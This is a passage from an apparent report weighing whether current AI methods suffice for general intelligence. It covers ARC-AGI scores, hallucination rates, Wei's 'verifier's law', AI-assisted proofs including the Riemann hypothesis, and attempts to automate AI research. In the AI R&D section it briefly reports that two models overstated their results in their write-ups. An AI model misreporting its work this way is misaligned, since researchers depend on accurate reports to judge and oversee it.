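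Deutsch's own account of human origins gives some reason to doubt his conclusion about objectives. He holds that the benefits of innovation can have had little or no effect on the evolution of the brain, because in a typical generation nobody invented anything. In his account, evolution favoured brains that could copy complicated behaviour, and creativity came with this because copying someone requires guessing what they are trying to do. Predicting human text is also a kind of copying, so it might have a similar side effect. Deutsch does not rule out that people could evolve an AGI in a simulated environment, but he objects that it would be immoral because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering.

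His standard for AGI is also higher than the one used here. A system that could do virtually any cognitive task on request, but never chose a task for itself, would meet this report's definition but not his. He told The Spectator Australia that the field is nowhere near AGI and that large language models are not the way to reach it. But Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable, though very hard.

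### Coping with unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, thinks models depend too much on having seen similar problems before. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". If so, models should do badly at problems that are simple but new, and he designed the ARC-AGI tests to check whether they do.

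In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that at each step the program receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It must discover the objects, rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the program takes on each level with a human baseline. A program scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than that baseline.

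People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but at first AI systems could hardly play them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a study of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example in which Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. On the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, Opus turned its mistake into a new rule about clicking on targets and never recovered.

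This was the kind of failure Chollet had predicted, but it lasted less than six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard set-up | Score with reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
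| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

Part of the apparent gap therefore came from how people ran the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories had tripled GPT-5.6's results. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model's weights. Their software has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan.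 GPT-6 Astra did not need this software. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the workings of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was just as quick. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. The winning teams trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, far more practice than a person needs. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent.

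Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has responded with plans for ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test an "invention gap" by setting tasks that need new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. No fixed set of games could show that a system has this ability, though it is fair to complain that the target keeps moving.

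Chollet was right that developers would need more than larger pretraining runs. The systems that beat his tests work through each new problem in steps and revise their answers along the way. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he had expected the field to move towards systems that adapt to new problems like this. The gap he identified led developers to change their methods, and progress has continued so far.

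The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do not abstract reliably. The rule x + y = y + x holds for all numbers, but a network trained on examples may follow it only in cases that resemble those examples. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables.

In June 2025, Marcus drew attention to a study by Apple researchers that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models could solve the puzzle with a few discs but failed completely at around ten, which takes 1,023 moves, although the same simple procedure works for any number. Critics of the study replied that the models were running out of room to list the moves, and that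 the models could have written a short program to solve the puzzle.

Marcus considered this a point in his favour. A month later, he wrote that models which get their answers by running code had accidentally vindicated the combined approach. Some of the ARC-AGI results support him. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a solver with no neural network, which scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53 per cent in the competition, more than either scored alone. But GPT-6 Astra can write rules without a separate symbolic system built into it, so even if abstraction needs symbols, developers may not need to design them.

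### Learning on the job, and from less data

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks developers are training AI to predict the wrong thing. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen if the model acts. Animals learn from the consequences of their actions throughout their lives. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can't build up skill over months as a new employee does. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake language models.

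Just continuing to train a network on new tasks does not work well. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent near the start to 77 per cent, about the same as that of a much simpler linear model, because it was gradually losing its ability to learn. The researchers prevented the decline by repeatedly resetting a few of the network's least useful units.

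Developers can partly make up for not updating a model's weights by letting it keep a record of what it has done. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped when models retained their reasoning, which suggests that such records can help greatly within a task. Agents with fixed weights also already do much of the work of AI research. But written records do not convey every skill. A doctor with good handover notes can take charge of a ward, but no notes would teach a beginner to perform surgery. If many jobs depend on skills like surgery, models with fixed weights will fall short in them until developers find a good way to update the weights.

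Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, emphasises how much data models need. Calcalist quotes him as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while a large model trains on some 20 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. One reply is that evolution has given children much of what they would otherwise have to learn. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little practice, and evolution can't have prepared them for those.

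Ilya Sutskever suspects that emotions give people an early signal of how well they are doing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*. In reinforcement learning, a value function provides this kind of signal by estimating partway through a task how well it is going. For example, a chess player who loses a queen for nothing knows at once that something has gone wrong, without finishing the game. Without an equally good signal, Sutskever expects models to stay uneven, passing difficult benchmarks and then failing at basic tasks.

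According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever divided the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, with another age of research beginning in 2026. He predicted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

It is too early to judge that prediction. The recent acceleration in pretraining would support it only if it came mainly from better methods. Small experiments suggest that ordinary neural networks can learn from much less data than they usually get. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December a model with 76 million parameters, also trained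 from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In August, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected rumours that the company's first model was coming soon and that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Sutskever does not think a missing principle will keep AI below human level permanently. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in a *Quote of the day* column for TechRadar, repeats his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can do.

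### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models will never learn from text how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build what he calls world models at a new company, AMI Labs. A world model is a function f that takes the present state of the world, s, and a possible action, a, and predicts the next state:

s_next = f(s, a)

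LeCun says a machine with such a model can plan by computing where many sequences of actions would lead and then carrying out the best one (Brown University, 2026). His models predict a summary of the next state rather than every pixel, because much of what a camera records, such as fluttering leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says AI also needs lasting memory, reasoning, the ability to plan at several levels of detail, and safety built into its design rather than added later by fine-tuning.

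LeCun supports his case with a calculation, set out by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

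So a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the model has through text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

But the calculation counts bytes without measuring how much anyone can learn from them. Each further second of looking at a wall adds little new information, whereas people write text to pass on what they know. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. Leading models also train on pictures and sound, so a limit on text alone would not apply to them.

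LeCun used to make a broader prediction, that a model's answers become less likely to be right as they get longer. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token and can never recover, its chance of still being right after n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens will be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models now write at this length and often reach the right answer, because they can go back and correct their mistakes, which the formula assumes is impossible.

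LeCun's position in 2026 is narrower. IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in October he said language models get excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he pointed out that nobody has built a level-5 self-driving car, one that needs no human driver on any road, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called language models "completely useless" on signals such as video or industrial sensor data.

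Recent test results do little to refute this. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that a language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. But that world is a grid of 16 colours with exact rules, and LeCun already expects language models to do well in such predictable worlds. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but they serve only certain areas. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes new evidence from LeCun himself, an October study in which he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with the right training data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. But a robot needs much more than a good representation of the world to tidy a kitchen.

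If LeCun is right, robots will lag behind software until developers adopt something like world models. Adopting them would again be a change of method, and a fairly modest one, since his models are also neural networks trained by gradient descent.

### Do all models guess when they don't know?

Critics also complain that models are unreliable. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* recalls that Sutskever, in 2023, considered reliability possibly the hardest challenge for deep learning. One part of it is easy to measure, namely whether a model admits that it does not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates:

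guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent.

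Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a guessing rate of 59 per cent gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions, while the one with a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two and responds "I don't know" to the rest.

All four models are large neural networks whose developers used broadly similar methods, yet the highest rate is almost fifteen times the lowest. If those methods imposed a single fixed limit on how well a model can recognise its own ignorance, the rates should have been about the same. The way developers train a particular model evidently matters a great deal.

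Adam Kalai and three colleagues offered a likely reason in 2025. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right is worth p points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Developers who train a model to do well on such tests are teaching it to guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then pays only if:

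p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

This simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

A model can have a low guessing rate and still be unreliable. A model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, and the test covers factual questions, not mistakes in a long piece of work. The figures show that models built with present methods needn't guess half the time, but not that developers will reduce every kind of error to an acceptable level.

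### The case that present methods are enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long believed that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he listed computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as developers scale it up. Predicting text is one such objective, and reinforcement learning provides others. He sees similar gains from adding computation to either. He thinks broad training combined with a long working memory may provide most of what critics want from learning on the job.

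Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, expects even faster progress. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He answers LeCun by arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that would leave people very little chance of competing with it.

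In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Pachocki expects AI to be improving itself within a few years, and bases this on OpenAI's internal results. If that happens, AI systems could search for the missing ideas themselves, and a conceptual gap that might have occupied people for decades could close much sooner. This depends on AI being good at research that produces new ideas, and tests of that ability have given mixed results so far.

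Both sides have a financial interest in being right. Amodei and Pachocki work for companies that have spent enormous sums on present methods, and LeCun and Sutskever have between them raised billions of dollars from investors who are betting that those methods will fall short. OpenAI's staff have evidence that outsiders lack, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously but also makes those forecasts hard to check.

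### What counts as a new idea?

The two sides disagree partly because they count ideas differently. The best example is the turn from pretraining to reinforcement learning on reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. For each mathematics problem, DeepSeek's model wrote a group of attempts, and a program checked the final answers. The program then compared the reward for each attempt, r, with the rest of the group:

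advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that four of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

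One version of the model improved its score on a set of competition problems from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of doing so.

Reasoning systems were built from existing techniques. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and since 2022 they had been getting better answers from language models by having them write out their working. Yet ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs", and in the same article maintained that AGI still needs new ideas. Someone else could reasonably describe reasoning systems as the same networks with more training and a different scoring method.

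A more useful test is whether developers could have got the same result by doing more of what they were already doing. GPT-5.2 has a pretraining loss close to GPT-4's but can do far more, so more of the same pretraining probably wouldn't have been enough. By this test, pretraining did have a conceptual gap. Developers closed it within about two years of GPT-4's release by combining existing techniques, without needing a theory of reasoning. The critics who said larger pretraining runs would not be enough were right, and so were the people who expected rapid progress to continue.

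The best-known survey of opinion about scaling has the same ambiguity. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. But respondents could disagree about whether reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had only just become prominent, was a current approach, so two people with identical expectations could have given opposite answers. Someone who expected AGI within five years could also have answered "very unlikely" if they thought it required one more good idea, which developers would find in time.

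That survey is from an earlier stage of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures from June 2026 are newer, but they measure when experts expect AGI to arrive, not how many of the 76 per cent would still give the same answer.

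## Can AI solve tasks whose success is hard to check?

AI's clearest successes in 2026 came on tasks where a program can quickly check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 counts the levels a model completes, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Much of the cognitive work people do is harder to check. A government may wait ten years to learn whether a school reform worked, and even then people will argue about it. If AI improves mainly on tasks that are easy to check, it could keep breaking records without becoming general, and it might be poor at finding whatever ideas it still lacks.

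### The verifier's law

Von Neumann promised a machine for any task that someone could specify precisely. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar promise about any task that is easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he proposes a "verifier's law" that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy the results are to verify, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

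A verifiable task is one whose proposed solutions someone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scale: many checks can run at once
- low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

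Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

The five properties matter because reinforcement learning relies on scoring many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts on average. In 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). A checker that takes one second per attempt can score all 5,000 in under an hour and a half. If each check took a week and only one could run at a time, scoring them would take about 96 years.

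Noise does more harm than one might expect. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes by mistake. If the checker passes every right attempt, the share of passed attempts that really are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, this is only 9 per cent. Training would mostly reward whatever fools the checker.

A continuous reward helps most when success is rare. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the others in its group. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, then in 98 per cent of groups all 16 attempts fail and get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, training could favour the failures that came closest. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many problems also produces a continuous reward.

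### Packing hexagons and testing a diet

One of Wei's examples has all five properties. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A proposed solution lists the small hexagons' positions and angles, and a program checks that none of the 55 pairs overlap and that all 66 corners lie inside the large hexagon. The score is the large hexagon's side length. The check takes a fraction of a second, and nobody can dispute the result.

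In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs that produce solutions, a checker scores them, and the system builds new programs from the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a trial on 67 mathematical problems, in which AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight.

Even the hexagon check can't confirm that an arrangement is the smallest possible, only that it is smaller than another. AlphaEvolve could therefore find the best arrangement without anyone knowing it had.

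A diet is much harder to check. Wei points out that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether this is good for people. The task lacks most of the other properties too. People disagree about what makes a diet good, since one that adds a year of life might make the rest of life less enjoyable. Each test needs its own volunteers, so nobody can test thousands of diets at once. The results are also noisy, because volunteers cheat and many would have stayed healthy anyway.

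Suppose that 10 per cent of people on an ordinary diet have a heart attack within ten years, and that the new diet would cut this to 9 per cent. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many people each group needs if a trial is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate, 0.095, and d is the difference, 0.01. Each group needs about 14,000 people, who must keep to their diets for ten years to produce one score for one attempt.

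Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. Because of this selection bias, benchmark results show that AI solves tasks that are easy to check, but they cover too few hard-to-check tasks for a comparison.

AI has also become good at some tasks that are hard to check. No program can reliably score a translated novel or a comforting conversation, yet language models do well at both because they learned from vast numbers of human examples. Nobody has to judge the quality of the text during pretraining, because the loss provides a check that is quick and easy to compute and gives a continuous score. The tasks most likely to remain unsolved are therefore those that are hard to check and have few examples to copy, such as original research.

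### Open problems in mathematics

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, so mathematics is a good place to test the law. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of hard problems with definite answers. When Epoch launched the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. The model also solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved.

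The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. Open problems have no answer key, but mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had sorted them into 372 groups and given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

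AI Impacts found that conjectures have a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians would take about ten years to solve this many problems out of 4,000. Many of the problems were also important. Leech and colleagues report that the release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked highest.

Earlier in the year, AI systems had worked through the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. The table compares OpenAI's release with two attempts by Google DeepMind, described in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

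| Problems | Date in 2026 | Attempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems marked open | January | 700 | 4 new solutions; 9 forgotten ones found |
| Open Erdős problems written in formal logic | May | 353 | 9 solved |
| Open problems across mathematics | October | About 4,000 | About 234 solved in full; progress on 138 more |

The share of problems solved rose from 0.6 to 2.5 to about 6 per cent, but this is only a rough measure of improvement because the problems differed. A computer can check that a proof is correct more easily than anyone can check that it is new. In January, DeepMind's system found more old solutions than new ones. The previous Christmas, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved one of the problems, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977.

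Bloom's list still had 652 open problems in August, against 565 solved ones.

### What the unsolved problems show

OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. Lean could in principle have checked a proof of any of them, so having an easy way to check proofs was not enough for the model to make progress.

Low effort is part of the explanation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computation at $100 to $1,000 and note that it rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. OpenAI got one of its best results outside this standard procedure.

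Proofs also lack the fifth of Wei's properties. A proof with one bad step may be worthless, and a checker can't measure how close it came to being correct. Some of the remaining problems may have no proof.

AI has done best in some fields of mathematics, including number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, according to Quanta Magazine. Finished proofs are about equally easy to check in every field, so something else must explain the difference, such as how much related work the models were trained on or how well existing methods suit the field.

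No number of unsolved problems can refute the law, because each one might be impossible or might take longer to solve. Wei also made a bolder prediction, that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. People can test that prediction, but it usually doesn't cover open conjectures because they lack a continuous reward.

The safest conclusion from the 3,600 failures is that one model could not solve those problems with modest effort in 2026. Even a failure on a famous problem can go out of date within months, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

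### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what we now call the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense when s is a complex number with a real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of s in a standard way. Apart from some well-understood cases, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of these zeros is always exactly 1/2. The hypothesis matters because these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

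In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. During the attempt, it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. OpenAI's October release contained a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, this limits the error to about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

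On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. He had made the proof with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. In about a day, the communities had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved only that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted every step.

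Few people had expected this so soon. In April, Quanta Magazine quoted the mathematician Terence Tao comparing AI systems to jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis was also the second million-dollar Millennium Prize problem that AI had helped to solve within three months. In September, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported the first, a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move.

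However, Claude did not work alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Kakaes writes that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. A person may therefore have supplied some of the judgement that no checker could provide.

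### New concepts or known ones recombined?

If AI only recombines what people already know, it might run out of problems it can solve once it has tried the useful combinations. It would then be little help with problems that need a truly new concept.

Many of the solutions look like recombinations of existing methods. Scientific American wrote that one OpenAI proof combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suspects that some problems stayed open because their reputation for being hard discouraged people from working on them. On his account, the fact that they stayed open was never strong evidence that solving them required a new idea.

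The most admired results combine ideas nobody had thought to combine. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

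Roman Sauer was similarly surprised in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says OpenAI's model used one of his own tricks in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics.

The proof about zeros above 7/8 contains a new sieve, a method for counting numbers such as primes by filtering out the rest. But Leech and colleagues report that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Another October proof settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been unable to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from the fractions, and the model's proof does not need one.

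Tao said in March that mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It is too early to tell which of these the argument provides. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That suggests connections on a very large scale, but the 17 million lines may also contain new concepts.

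By Tao's own standard, a new connection can be enough to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Reasoning models also came from combining known techniques, so closing a conceptual gap does not always require a new concept. The October and November proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can close some conceptual gaps, but weaker evidence that it could invent something like calculus, where people had to decide what to define before they could state the theorems.

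### Can AI find new ideas in AI research?

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

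AI research lies between those cases. A researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it, but this may take days and be expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's saving in computation, and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

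Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

This task had an objective, continuous score, but trials were slow and expensive. If each trial run cost $50, a budget of $5,000 would pay for only 100, whereas AlphaEvolve can check 100 arrangements of hexagons in moments. The researchers who invented the human method couldn't afford unlimited trials either, so they must have been better at choosing which ideas to test. One task isn't enough to show how general this weakness is, but it contrasts sharply with results in mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro, from the same family as Sol, twice solved a problem at the first attempt after the leading mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on it.

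Some research has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The sample was tiny, and those judges had their own answers in mind. Still, the agents did well on work that a computer can check, such as getting the code to run, and badly on work that needed an expert's judgement.

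Anthropic's own figures look more impressive. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is compatible with the two experiments, because much of research is making code faster, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work while contributing a smaller share of the ideas. Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and Epoch's experiment is a reason to be careful with models' opinions of AI research.

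The pretraining figures are the best sign that somebody is finding better methods. Cotra and colleagues at METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Under the simple scaling law L = aC^(−b), where L is loss and C is computation, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the growth in log C. If OpenAI had been increasing its computation fourfold each year, it would have had to increase it by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year to make the loss fall seven times as fast with the same methods. No company can do that, so if the acceleration is real, much of it must have come from better methods or data.

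Loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A fall of that size would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, and would take just under one at the new rate.

The figures do not show whether people or AI had the ideas. OpenAI's post suggested that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, which implies that this had not yet begun. Such advances are plausible because pretraining loss is an objective, continuous score, and researchers can try an idea on a small model in a few hours before testing it on a large one. For this kind of AI research, the expense of checking may slow AI down without stopping it. Questions such as which problem to study or what an odd result means have no such score, so less expensive scoring would not help with them.

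### Making hard tasks checkable

People can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a computer program. Writing the tests takes hours, but a computer can then check each program in seconds. Lean made proofs of open problems easier to check in a similar way. People spent decades building Lean and similar systems and writing out ordinary mathematics in a form these systems could use. A computer could then check in a day proofs that would have taken human referees years.

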